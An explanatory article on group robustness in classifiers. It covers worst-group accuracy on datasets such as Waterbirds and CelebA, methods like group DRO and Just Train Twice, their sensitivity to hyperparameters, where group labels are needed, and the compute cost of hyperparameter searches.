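# Tuning and choosing models for group robustness, with and without group labels

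## Groups, worst-group accuracy and the three places where group labels are used

Group robustness is the study of classifiers that stay accurate on every identifiable part of their data, not only on average. A classifier sorts inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into a fixed set of classes. Its average accuracy, the share of examples it sorts correctly, can be very high even when it fails on some small part of the data. This failure usually comes from a spurious correlation, in which a feature occurs with a class in the training data. The classifier learns to rely on the feature and can then misclassify examples where the two do not occur together.

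In a typical case from *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but it recognized only 72.6% of the waterbirds shown against a land background. The paper compares this classifier with four training methods meant to fix this kind of failure.

| Training method | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst-served group |
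|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| CVaR DRO (trains on the examples with the highest loss) | 96.0% | 75.9% |
| Learning from Failure (gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard) | 91.2% | 78.0% |
| Just Train Twice (gives more weight to an earlier model's mistakes) | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO (minimizes the loss of the worst-served group) | 93.5% | 91.4% |

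On these numbers, group DRO is the best choice for a bird classifier, although it gives up about four points of average accuracy. But it requires a background label for every training image. The other methods also depend on background labels, though less visibly, because Liu and colleagues tried several settings for every method and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on a smaller, labelled set of images.

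### Groups and group labels

The bird images come from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water scenes from another. Each image therefore has a class (waterbird or landbird) and an attribute (land or water background). The background is the spurious attribute, because it matches the class for about 95% of each kind of bird in the training data but should not decide the prediction.

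A group is one combination of class and attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. A group label records which group an example belongs to. The class is already known, so only the attribute still has to be recorded. Many papers call group labels attribute labels, bias labels or subgroup annotations. The counts in the table below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the last column gives the accuracies that Liu and colleagues measured for ordinary training.

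| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Test accuracy, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 99.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 72.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 96.3% |

The birds on the wrong background are the bias-conflicting examples, where the usual link between attribute and class does not hold. They make up 240 of the 4,795 training images. A classifier that used only the background would get all of them wrong and still have 95% accuracy on the training set.

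### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Write $\mathrm{acc}_g(\theta)$ for the accuracy on group $g$ of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $p_g$ for that group's share of the data. Average accuracy weights the groups by their shares. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) is simply the lowest of the group accuracies, as in the definition in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026):

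$$\mathrm{Avg}(\theta)=\sum_{g} p_g\,\mathrm{acc}_g(\theta), \qquad \mathrm{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g}\,\mathrm{acc}_g(\theta).$$

Some papers give the worst-group error instead, which is one minus the WGA.

Average accuracy depends on the mix of groups. For the Waterbirds model in the table, weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set, as Sagawa and colleagues do, gives an average of 97.3%. Weighting every test image equally gives about 86%, because the test set has as many landbirds on water as on land. WGA is 72.6% either way. As long as the kinds of images within each group don't change, average accuracy can't fall below WGA, whatever the mix of groups.

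### Ordinary training and group DRO

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM). It uses a loss $\ell$, a number that is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability, and looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all $n$ training examples:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ its class. The 56 waterbirds on land contribute about 1% of the terms in this sum, so a model can do badly on them without increasing the sum much. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, add that ERM relies on the spurious attribute when that attribute is also the easier thing to learn.

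Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, changes the quantity that training minimizes. It averages the loss inside each group first and then takes the largest of those averages:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g}\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. The 56 waterbirds on land now have as much say as the 3,498 landbirds on land. In practice the algorithm keeps one weight per group and raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on.

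Group DRO takes its name from the more general problem of minimizing the worst expected loss over a set of possible test distributions. Sagawa and colleagues take that set to be all mixtures of the groups. The worst mixture can always be one that puts all its weight on a single group, so the formula needs only a maximum over groups. It also requires the group label $g_i$ for every training example. Group DRO is therefore the standard method for users with full labels, and Liu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound on what to expect from methods that train without group labels.

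### The other three standard datasets

Most of the literature reports results on Waterbirds and three larger datasets.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and gender is the spurious attribute. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. The smallest group contains the pairs whose second sentence has a negation word but follows from the first, which make up 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs.

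In CivilComments, a classifier must label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious attributes are mentions of eight demographic identities. The training set has 269,038 comments, and the smallest group is the 1,003 toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, give the training counts by group:

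| Dataset and class | Attribute | Count | Attribute | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond | Women | 22,880 | Men | 1,387 |
| CelebA, not blond | Women | 71,629 | Men | 66,874 |
| MultiNLI, contradiction | No negation | 57,498 | Negation | 11,158 |
| MultiNLI, entailment | No negation | 67,376 | Negation | 1,521 |
| MultiNLI, neutral | No negation | 66,630 | Negation | 1,992 |
| CivilComments, toxic | No identity mentioned | 12,731 | Identity mentioned | 17,784 |
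| CivilComments, non-toxic | No identity mentioned | 148,186 | Identity mentioned | 90,337 |

The classes are imbalanced in three of the four datasets. 23% of the Waterbirds training images show waterbirds, 15% of the CelebA images show blond hair, and 11% of the comments are toxic. MultiNLI's three classes are almost equal in size.

The table shows CivilComments with four coarse groups, but the usual evaluation, which goes back to *WILDS* (2020), pairs each of the eight identities with each class. The resulting 16 groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Group DRO is not designed for overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues trained it on the four coarse groups and evaluated it on the 16. The overlap also explains why papers report different training set sizes. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists 148,304 training examples, which is the total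 you get by counting a comment once for every identity it mentions and leaving out comments that mention none.

ERM shows the same gap on all three datasets. In Liu and colleagues' runs, it reached 95.6% average accuracy and 47.2% WGA on CelebA, 82.4% and 67.9% on MultiNLI, and 92.6% and 57.4% on CivilComments. The worst group is not always the smallest. On MultiNLI, the model did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word but reached 80.4% on the smaller group of entailed pairs with a negation word. On CivilComments, it did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, a group more than twice the size of the smallest. The worst group depends on the model, so finding it requires measuring accuracy on every group.

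### How developers choose a model

Training adjusts a network's parameters, often many millions of numbers. Hyperparameters are numbers set before training starts or from outside the training process. The learning rate controls how large each adjustment is. Weight decay, also known as an $\ell_2$ penalty, controls how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero, and the batch size is the number of examples used for each adjustment. The length of training is also a hyperparameter, measured in epochs, or passes through the training data. Many group robustness methods add hyperparameters of their own, and the values chosen often decide how well a method does.

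Developers usually try several combinations of hyperparameters, such as learning rate and weight decay. During each run they also save copies of the network, called checkpoints, because a network can behave quite differently after 10 epochs than after 200. Model selection means choosing one checkpoint from all those saved across all runs. With two learning rates, three weight decays and a checkpoint after each of 100 epochs, there are 600 candidates.

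Accuracy on the training data is of little use for choosing between models. Sagawa and colleagues found that standard ERM models on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI got at least 99.9% of the training examples right even in the worst group, while their WGA on test data was between 41% and 66%. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a validation set, compute a selection criterion on it for every candidate, and keep the candidate with the best value. The criterion can be average accuracy, WGA, or a measure such as worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, which needs no group labels. Developers keep a third portion of the data, the test set, out of the process until the choice is final, because a score on data used to make the choice would overstate the chosen model's performance.

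A poor criterion can pick a weak model from a good set of candidates. If the best of the 600 candidates has a test WGA of 88% and the criterion picks one with 80%, the eight-point difference is the selection loss.

### Labels in training, in validation and in testing

Group labels can be used at any of these stages. In training, they help determine the model's parameters, as in the group DRO objective. In validation, they make it possible to compute WGA for each candidate and select by it. In testing, they are used only to report the finished model's WGA. The classifier never receives group labels as input, only the picture of the bird.

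Group labels are expensive to collect, so it matters which stage uses them. For CivilComments, somebody has to read each comment and mark every identity it mentions. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, point out that annotators can be biased and that privacy may rule out collecting sensitive attributes. Someone also has to know which attribute is spurious before labelling can start. Labelling only the validation set takes less work because it is smaller than the training set. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images and 4,795 training images, and CelebA has 19,867 and 162,770.

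Yang and colleagues evaluated 20 training methods on 12 datasets in three situations, which cover most of what a user may face.

| Group labels in | How the user can train | How the user can select | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation sets | On the losses of known groups | By validation WGA | Group DRO |
| Validation set only | Without known groups for the training examples | By validation WGA | Just Train Twice |
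| Neither | On class labels or guessed groups | By a criterion that needs no group labels | Group DRO with classes as groups |

The last row reflects how Yang and colleagues handled missing group labels. They applied group-based methods to classes instead and replaced validation WGA with worst-class accuracy. They consider this the hardest and most realistic of the three situations.

Papers often describe a method as needing no group labels when only its training set can do without them. For example, Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, then trains a second model on data in which the training examples the first model got wrong are repeated several times. Neither step uses a group label, but Liu and colleagues state openly that they chose the number of epochs for the first model and the number of repeats by validation WGA. Idrissi and colleagues stress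 that all seven methods they compared, including ERM, needed attribute labels in the validation set for model selection. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) still selects the checkpoint with the best WGA for every method, even those designed to do without group labels in both training and validation.

Recent comparisons tend to show where each method uses group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) puts unsupervised methods and methods that use validation labels in separate tiers. A results table in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) has one symbol for labels used in training and another for labels used only for tuning and early stopping.

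Stating only whether group labels are used in the validation set can still mislead, because those labels are sometimes used for more than choosing a model. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents POTER, a method that weights each training example by how well it matches a reference set. On Waterbirds, the reference set consists of the bias-conflicting validation images, so group labels affect training even though the training set has none.

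Some methods use no group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) applies a fixed disturbance to the inputs of a fully trained model and uses the predictions that flip to find bias-conflicting examples, which flip far more often. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised WGA on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% with true group labels. Jo and colleagues also ran POTER with the whole validation set as its reference and selected models by mean validation accuracy. WGA on Waterbirds fell only from 90.9% to 89.3%. The Waterbirds validation set is much more balanced than the training set, which probably helped.

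Even these two results depend on group labels in the test set, because computing WGA requires them. A user who has no group labels anywhere can run either method, but cannot measure on their own data whether it worked.

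## Why group robustness methods are sensitive to their settings

Most group robustness methods give some training examples more weight than others. The user has to choose settings for how to find those examples and how much extra weight to give them, and values that work well on one dataset often don't work on another.

### Just Train Twice

The first of JTT's two models, the identification model, trains with ERM for only $T$ epochs. The training examples that it gets wrong form the error set:

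$$E=\{(x_i,y_i):\ \hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}.$$

The second model trains on each example from $E$ $\lambda$ times per epoch and on every other example once, so in effect it minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary ERM. The method depends on $E$ containing many examples from the groups on which ERM does badly. On Waterbirds, $E$ should contain many such examples while the identification model still classifies mostly by background, because its mistakes are then largely birds on the wrong background.

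Liu and colleagues varied $T$ between 20 and 100 epochs on Waterbirds. WGA was high between 40 and 60 epochs and lower outside that range. If training stops too early, the network makes many mistakes that have little to do with the background. If it runs too long, the network eventually memorizes even the birds on the wrong background, which leaves the error set empty.

The table shows an example of a useful error set. The approximate counts follow from the shares that Liu and colleagues report, and the last column applies $\lambda=100$, the factor they chose for Waterbirds.

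| Group | Training images | In the error set | Images per epoch in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 3,900 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 7,000 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 4,900 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 14,500 |

The error set includes nearly all the waterbirds on land, but more than half of it is waterbirds on water, whose background matches their class. Liu and colleagues suspect that these are included because waterbirds are the rarer class. Removing them lowered JTT's WGA from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered WGA by only 0.7 points. So $T$ matters mainly because it affects the mix of groups in the error set, and it makes little difference which individual images are there.

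The factor $\lambda$ can also be too small or too large. At 100, about 260 images make up 85% of the second model's training data, and the largest group in the original data becomes the smallest. At 6, the value chosen for both text datasets, the training data would still contain more than ten landbirds on land for every waterbird on land. With a factor much larger than 100, the second model would train on little besides the same few hundred images.

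Liu and colleagues ended up with quite different values on their four datasets:

| Dataset | $T$ (epochs) | $\lambda$ | Share of the worst group that the error set catches | Worst group's share of the error set | Worst group's share of the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60 | 100 | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 1 | 50 | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MultiNLI | 2 | 6 | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
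| CivilComments | 2 | 6 | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

The gap between 60 epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA is partly due to dataset size. With the batch sizes used, the 60 epochs come to about 4,500 parameter updates and the one epoch to about 1,270. These counts still differ by a factor of more than three, so counting updates instead of epochs wouldn't give a value that works for every dataset.

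The makeup of the error set also varies by dataset. On MultiNLI, the worst group is only about twice as common in the error set as in the training data, and JTT improved on ERM by less than five points. On CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic comments are almost absent. The error set there reflects class rather than group, so JTT is doing something close to class balancing. Liu and colleagues note that simple label balancing does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

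Ordinary hyperparameters matter too. Liu and colleagues trained both models with the same learning rate and weight decay, so a change meant to improve the second model also changes which mistakes the first one makes after $T$ epochs. On the text datasets, they got the best results with a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) for each model.

### Group DRO and networks that fit everything

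Group DRO takes its groups from labels and has no error set to get wrong. Its difficulty is that a large network can fit every training example. Write $L_g$ for the average training loss in group $g$ and $\bar L$ for the average over all $n$ examples. Losses are never negative, so the total loss in one group can't exceed the total over all the data, and therefore

$$\max_g L_g\ \le\ \frac{n}{\min_g n_g}\,\bar L .$$

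On Waterbirds the fraction is 4,795/56, or about 86. If ERM drives the average loss to zero, the worst-group loss also goes to zero, so the same network minimizes both. A network can reach zero loss by memorizing the 56 waterbirds on land, which does little to help it recognize new ones.

Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs regularization to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They tried much stronger weight decay and early stopping, which ends training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test set.

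| Dataset | Regularization | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

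With standard settings, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and only slightly better on MultiNLI. But on Waterbirds it beat ERM by 17 points, even though both networks had fitted the training set completely.

Regularization alone doesn't help the worst group, and on the two image datasets it made ERM do worse on that group. When a network can't fit every training example, its mistakes under ERM fall mostly on the small groups. With strong weight decay on Waterbirds, ERM's accuracy on its worst training group was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. JTT's first stage relies on ERM making these mistakes on small groups.

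The weight decay required was far above the usual range. The default for these image networks is 0.0001, but Sagawa and colleagues raised it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. On MultiNLI, more weight decay did not help the text network, and only early stopping worked.

Even a well-regularized network generalizes less well on small groups. In the Waterbirds model with strong weight decay, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore proposed adding a term to each group's loss that grows as the group gets smaller:

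$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

For waterbirds on land this term is about eight times as large as for landbirds on land, so training pushes the smaller group's loss lower. The constant $C$ is another hyperparameter. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) found that the adjustment helped on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI.

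They also found that group DRO's validation WGA on Waterbirds became unstable after about 100 epochs, while training accuracy stayed near 100%. On CelebA, raising weight decay from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased test WGA from 81.7% to 87.8%. At a weight decay of 1, the value Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds, training failed to converge to a useful model. On Waterbirds, the same range of weight decays changed WGA by less than a point, so sensitivity to a setting also depends on the dataset.

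### CVaR DRO and the size of the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst part of a distribution. CVaR DRO minimizes the average loss of the fraction $\alpha$ of training examples with the highest loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad 0\le w_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

The cap on the weights $w_i$ prevents the maximum from putting all the weight on a single example. At $\alpha=1$, all weights must be equal, so the objective is ERM.

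With a small enough $\alpha$, the method is meant to protect every group without anyone specifying the groups. Suppose a group makes up a share $p_g\ge\alpha$ of the data. Spreading the weight evenly over its members gives each one $1/(p_g n)$, which is within the cap. The maximum is therefore at least as large as that group's average loss, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on the average loss of every group whose share is at least $\alpha$.

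Following this argument, one would set $\alpha$ to the share of the smallest group, which is hard to know without group labels. Even then, the tail may not contain the right examples, because it includes any example with a high loss, even ambiguous or mislabelled ones from the large groups. A small $\alpha$ makes training depend on a few difficult examples, and a large one brings it closer to ERM.

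Liu and colleagues selected $\alpha=0.2$ on Waterbirds, 0.5 on both text datasets and 0.00852 on CelebA, which is the smallest group's share of CelebA. On Waterbirds, the smallest group makes up 1.2% of the data, but they tried nothing below 0.1, so they didn't test the value the theory suggests.

They also looked at which examples were in the tail during training. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land made up a fluctuating 1% to 10% of the tail, compared with a constant 19% of JTT's error set. At times the tail contained as few as 20% of all waterbirds on land. On CelebA, blond men made up a slightly larger share of the tail than of JTT's error set, but the tail was so small that it contained only 13% of them, compared with nearly 95% for JTT's error set.

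CVaR DRO recomputes the tail at every step, so once the model improves on one set of examples, others take their place. To test whether this matters, Liu and colleagues changed JTT so that it recomputed its error set every $K$ epochs while the second model was training. WGA on Waterbirds was 88.6% with $K=50$ and 86.8% with $K=30$. It dropped to 72.1% at $K=20$ and 77.1% at $K=10$, even though they retuned the other hyperparameters for each value. That fits their explanation of CVaR DRO's weak results, though the test covers only one dataset.

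### Learning from Failure and the exponent $q$

Learning from Failure (LfF), which Nam and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains two networks side by side. The first is deliberately biased towards easy examples. Let $p_B$ be the probability that it gives to the correct class. Where ordinary training would use the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_B$, LfF uses a generalized version with an exponent $q$ between 0 and 1:

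$$\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=\frac{1-p_B^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla\ell_{\mathrm{GCE}}=p_B^{\,q}\;\nabla(-\log p_B).$$

The second formula multiplies each example's gradient from ordinary training, the direction in which it pushes the parameters, by $p_B^{\,q}$. Examples that the network already gets right therefore keep most of their influence, while examples it gets wrong lose more of theirs. The gap grows with $q$. The multiplier for an example with $p_B=0.9$ is 1.2 times the multiplier for one with $p_B=0.1$ at $q=0.1$, 3 times at $q=0.5$ and 7 times at $q=0.9$.

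The second network trains with cross-entropy, but each example has a weight that compares the two networks:

$$W=\frac{\log p_B}{\log p_B+\log p_D},$$

where $p_D$ is the second network's probability for the correct class. If the biased network has a loss of 2.0 on a waterbird on land and the second network a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.8. For an easy image with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 it is 0.2.

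If $q$ is too small, the first network is hardly biased, so the two networks have similar losses and most weights are near one half. If $q$ is too large, the first network fails to learn anything difficult, including hard examples from the large groups, and those examples also get high weights in the second network's training. The weights also change throughout training because both networks keep learning. Liu and colleagues see this as a source of instability, which JTT avoids by computing its error set once.

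They selected $q=0.5$ on Waterbirds and CelebA, 0.1 on MultiNLI and 0.00001 on CivilComments. The last value makes the loss nearly identical to cross-entropy, so training added almost no deliberate bias to the first network. LfF reached 58.8% WGA on CivilComments, compared with 57.4% for ERM. In the original experiments, $q$ had not been tuned.

### Why the window is short

All four methods change how much each example influences training. With weights $w_i$, every update follows the combined gradient

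$$\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

Once the network fits an example, that example's gradient is close to zero, so multiplying it by 100 changes little. Example weights therefore have most of their effect while the network still gets some examples wrong. Weight decay and early stopping keep the network from fitting every example, which is why Liu and colleagues link the sensitivity of JTT, CVaR DRO and LfF to these ordinary settings as well as to the methods' own. When they tuned JTT for average accuracy, which tends to favour weaker weight decay and longer training, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%, lower than with ordinary training.

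Balancing by class has the same problem. *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, a study of fine-tuning on image and text data, reports that repeating examples from rare classes or giving them more weight can make WGA fall as training continues, until it is no better than without balancing.

Methods that infer groups are also restricted by timing. Their signal is clearest after the network has learned the spurious feature but before it has learned, or memorized, enough to classify the bias-conflicting examples correctly. The length of that period depends on the data. In experiments on synthetic data, Qiu, Kuang and Goel, in *Complexity Matters*, found that networks learn the core features (those that should decide the prediction) more slowly when the spurious feature is simpler or more strongly correlated with the class. Errors should therefore reveal groups for longer when the shortcut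 is strong and simple. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, studied weak spurious signals and found that networks still relied on them, but that it was no longer possible to identify which examples contained the spurious feature.

The period also changes with the other hyperparameters. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with a high learning rate relied more on the core feature than networks trained with a low one. But on Waterbirds, JTT and group DRO did best at the lowest learning rate that Liu and colleagues tried. We can't tell from their search why the results differ, because they tried only three pairs of learning rate and weight decay, and the lowest learning rate was always paired with the strongest weight decay.

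### How much accuracy is at stake

Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) report the broadest measurement of this sensitivity on images in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*. The paper first appeared in June 2023 as *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, which presented a software package for comparing methods. The results below come from a later revision, which has the new title and cites papers from 2024.

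The benchmark covers eight methods on five image datasets and required training more than 5,000 models. Three of the methods infer groups, two use the validation set's group labels for more than selection, and three need group labels for the training set. For each method, Joshi and colleagues drew 16 random hyperparameter combinations from a grid. They took the three with the best validation WGA, ran each with three random seeds, and reported the best average.

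On every dataset, the worst combination of settings within the recommended ranges reached at most 30% of the WGA of the best one. For example, if the best combination gives 80%, the worst gives 24% or less. The gap was larger on datasets with more groups or classes. Joshi and colleagues point out that these datasets have many small groups with low accuracy, and settings that help one may not help the others. These results compare only the extremes, so they don't show how much WGA a typical choice within the ranges would lose.

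Their results on UrbanCars are closer to what a user might experience. In this dataset of urban and country cars, both the background and a second object are spurious attributes, which gives eight groups. Li and colleagues, who introduced the dataset in 2023, found that methods that reduced reliance on one attribute often increased reliance on the other, and they reported low WGA for all of these methods. Joshi and colleagues tuned the methods again with their 16 random combinations and improved on the earlier WGA by 23% on average and by up to 37%. They attributed the improvement to model selection, though other differences between the two sets of experiments may have contributed. Much of the methods' apparent weakness went away with different settings.

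A single setting is also hard to interpret without knowing the dataset and the other settings. The best number of epochs for JTT's identification model was 60 on Waterbirds, 2 on UrbanCars and 1 on CelebA. SPARE, a method that infers groups by clustering a network's early outputs within each class, needed only 2 epochs on Waterbirds, but it used a learning rate 100 times as high as JTT's and much weaker weight decay. Joshi and colleagues selected a weight decay of 1 for group DRO on CelebA and got a WGA of 89.4%, although Nguyen and colleagues had seen training fail at that value.

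To test whether it matters how quickly networks learn a spurious link, Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoSun, a dataset with two versions. The task is to recognize four kinds of scene, and the spurious attribute is an object pasted into the middle of each picture. In the fast version, each kind of object always comes from one category, so sports equipment is always a golf ball. In the slow version, sports equipment can be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and networks take longer to learn the link. The table shows WGA for ERM, three methods that infer groups and two that use true group labels in training. EIIL searches for the split of the training data that a reference model's loss is most sensitive to, and group balancing draws the same number of examples from every group for each batch.

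| Method | Groups | Fast version | Slow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| JTT | Inferred | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Inferred | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| EIIL | Inferred | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |
| Group DRO | True labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |

The slow version is easier for ERM and for the methods with true labels, yet JTT lost almost eight points on it and SPARE lost four. When the network learns the object slowly, it also uses the scene early in training. It therefore classifies more bias-conflicting examples correctly, and JTT leaves these out of its error set. Joshi and colleagues found that the inference methods assigned a larger fraction of bias-conflicting examples to the majority in the slow version. EIIL is an exception, but its small gain is within the variation between seeds. All methods were tuned with group labels, but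 this did not make up for the less accurate groups that JTT and SPARE inferred.

### Tabular data

On tabular data, where each example is a row of values such as age, occupation and income, some models are much less sensitive to their settings. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 kinds of model on eight such datasets, with more than 340,000 configurations. The robust methods, which included group DRO and CVaR DRO, all used a plain neural network. The comparison also included ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost, which adds trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones. None of the tree models used group information or a robust objective.

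The tree ensembles matched or beat the robust methods in WGA on almost every dataset. To compare sensitivity, Gardner and colleagues removed the settings that did badly everywhere and ranked the rest by performance. WGA fell more slowly down the ranking for the trees. The trees were also less sensitive to the selection criterion. Choosing by the lowest CVaR instead of the highest accuracy reduced group DRO's WGA by a significant amount and XGBoost's by very little.

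These results don't carry over directly to Waterbirds. The groups in these experiments are combinations of two personal attributes, usually race and sex, and don't involve the class. Accuracy and WGA also rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods, so there was less conflict between them for a robust method to resolve. The experiments also can't separate the effect of using trees from the effect of the training objective, because the robust objectives require gradient-based training, which doesn't work for trees. Gardner and colleagues therefore recommend tree ensembles as a default only for tabular data. On the largest dataset, their search over about 12,000 XGBoost configurations took one day on a CPU, while 3,250 runs of one robust method took 58 GPU-days.

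## What a hyperparameter search costs and how to make it cheaper

Good settings differ from one dataset to the next, so a user has to search for them again on every new dataset. The cost of the search grows by multiplication. Suppose a method has $A$ settings to try in its first stage, $B$ in its second stage and $O$ for the optimizer (learning rate, weight decay and so on), and each combination runs with $S$ random seeds. A full grid search then trains

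$$N=A\times B\times O\times S$$

final models. The stopping epoch of the final model adds nothing to $N$, because one run yields a checkpoint for every epoch.

### A worked count

A hyperparameter search for JTT on Waterbirds might try four training lengths for the identification model (20, 40, 60 or 80 epochs), four upsampling factors, and four pairs of learning rate and weight decay, with three seeds each. That makes $4\times4\times4\times3=192$ final models. A script that runs the whole method from scratch for each combination also trains 192 identification models.

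Most of those identification runs are repeats. The upsampling factor doesn't affect the first stage, so the same identification model can be used for all four factors. The four lengths can also come from one run, because a network that trains for 80 epochs passes through epochs 20, 40 and 60. The table shows epoch counts for the case where every final model trains for 300 epochs, the most Liu and colleagues allowed on Waterbirds.

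| Reuse of identification runs | Identification runs | Identification epochs | Final-model epochs | Total epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 192 | 9,600 | 57,600 | 67,200 |
| Across upsampling factors | 48 | 2,400 | 57,600 | 60,000 |
| Across factors and lengths | 12 | 960 | 57,600 | 58,560 |

Reusing the identification models cuts first-stage training by 90% but total training by only 13%, because most of the training happens in the second stage. Reuse saves a larger share of the total on the text datasets, where Liu and colleagues trained identification models for one or two epochs and final models for at most five.

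A checkpoint is equivalent to a separate, shorter run only if the learning rate doesn't depend on the run's planned length. Liu and colleagues kept the rate constant for their image networks. One of their optimizers for text lowered it steadily over the run, so a network halfway through a two-epoch run would differ from one at the end of a one-epoch run.

Counting epochs also understates the compute used in JTT's second stage, because upsampling makes each epoch longer. With the error set of about 260 images described earlier, an epoch on Waterbirds grows from 4,795 images to about 9,700 at a factor of 20 and 30,300 at a factor of 100. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* reports 567 minutes for JTT on Waterbirds with a factor of 50, on an H100, a data-centre GPU. If all 192 models took that long, the search would take about 76 days on one H100.

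### Search budgets in published comparisons

A full grid search usually takes too much compute when a study compares many methods, so most such studies sample random combinations of settings. The last column gives the number of final models for one method on one dataset.

| Study | Random combinations | Repeats | Final models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 16 | Best one, with 3 seeds | 19 |
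| Joshi and colleagues | 16 | Best three, with 3 seeds each | 25 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 50 | All of them, 5 runs each | 250 |

Repeating only the best combinations greatly reduces the number of models to train. In the worked example, running all 64 combinations once and then the best three with three more seeds each takes 73 final models, instead of the 192 needed to run every combination with three seeds. However, a good combination may be dropped because of an unlucky first run. For JTT on CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.7 points in WGA across five runs, which is more than enough to change the ranking of the combinations.

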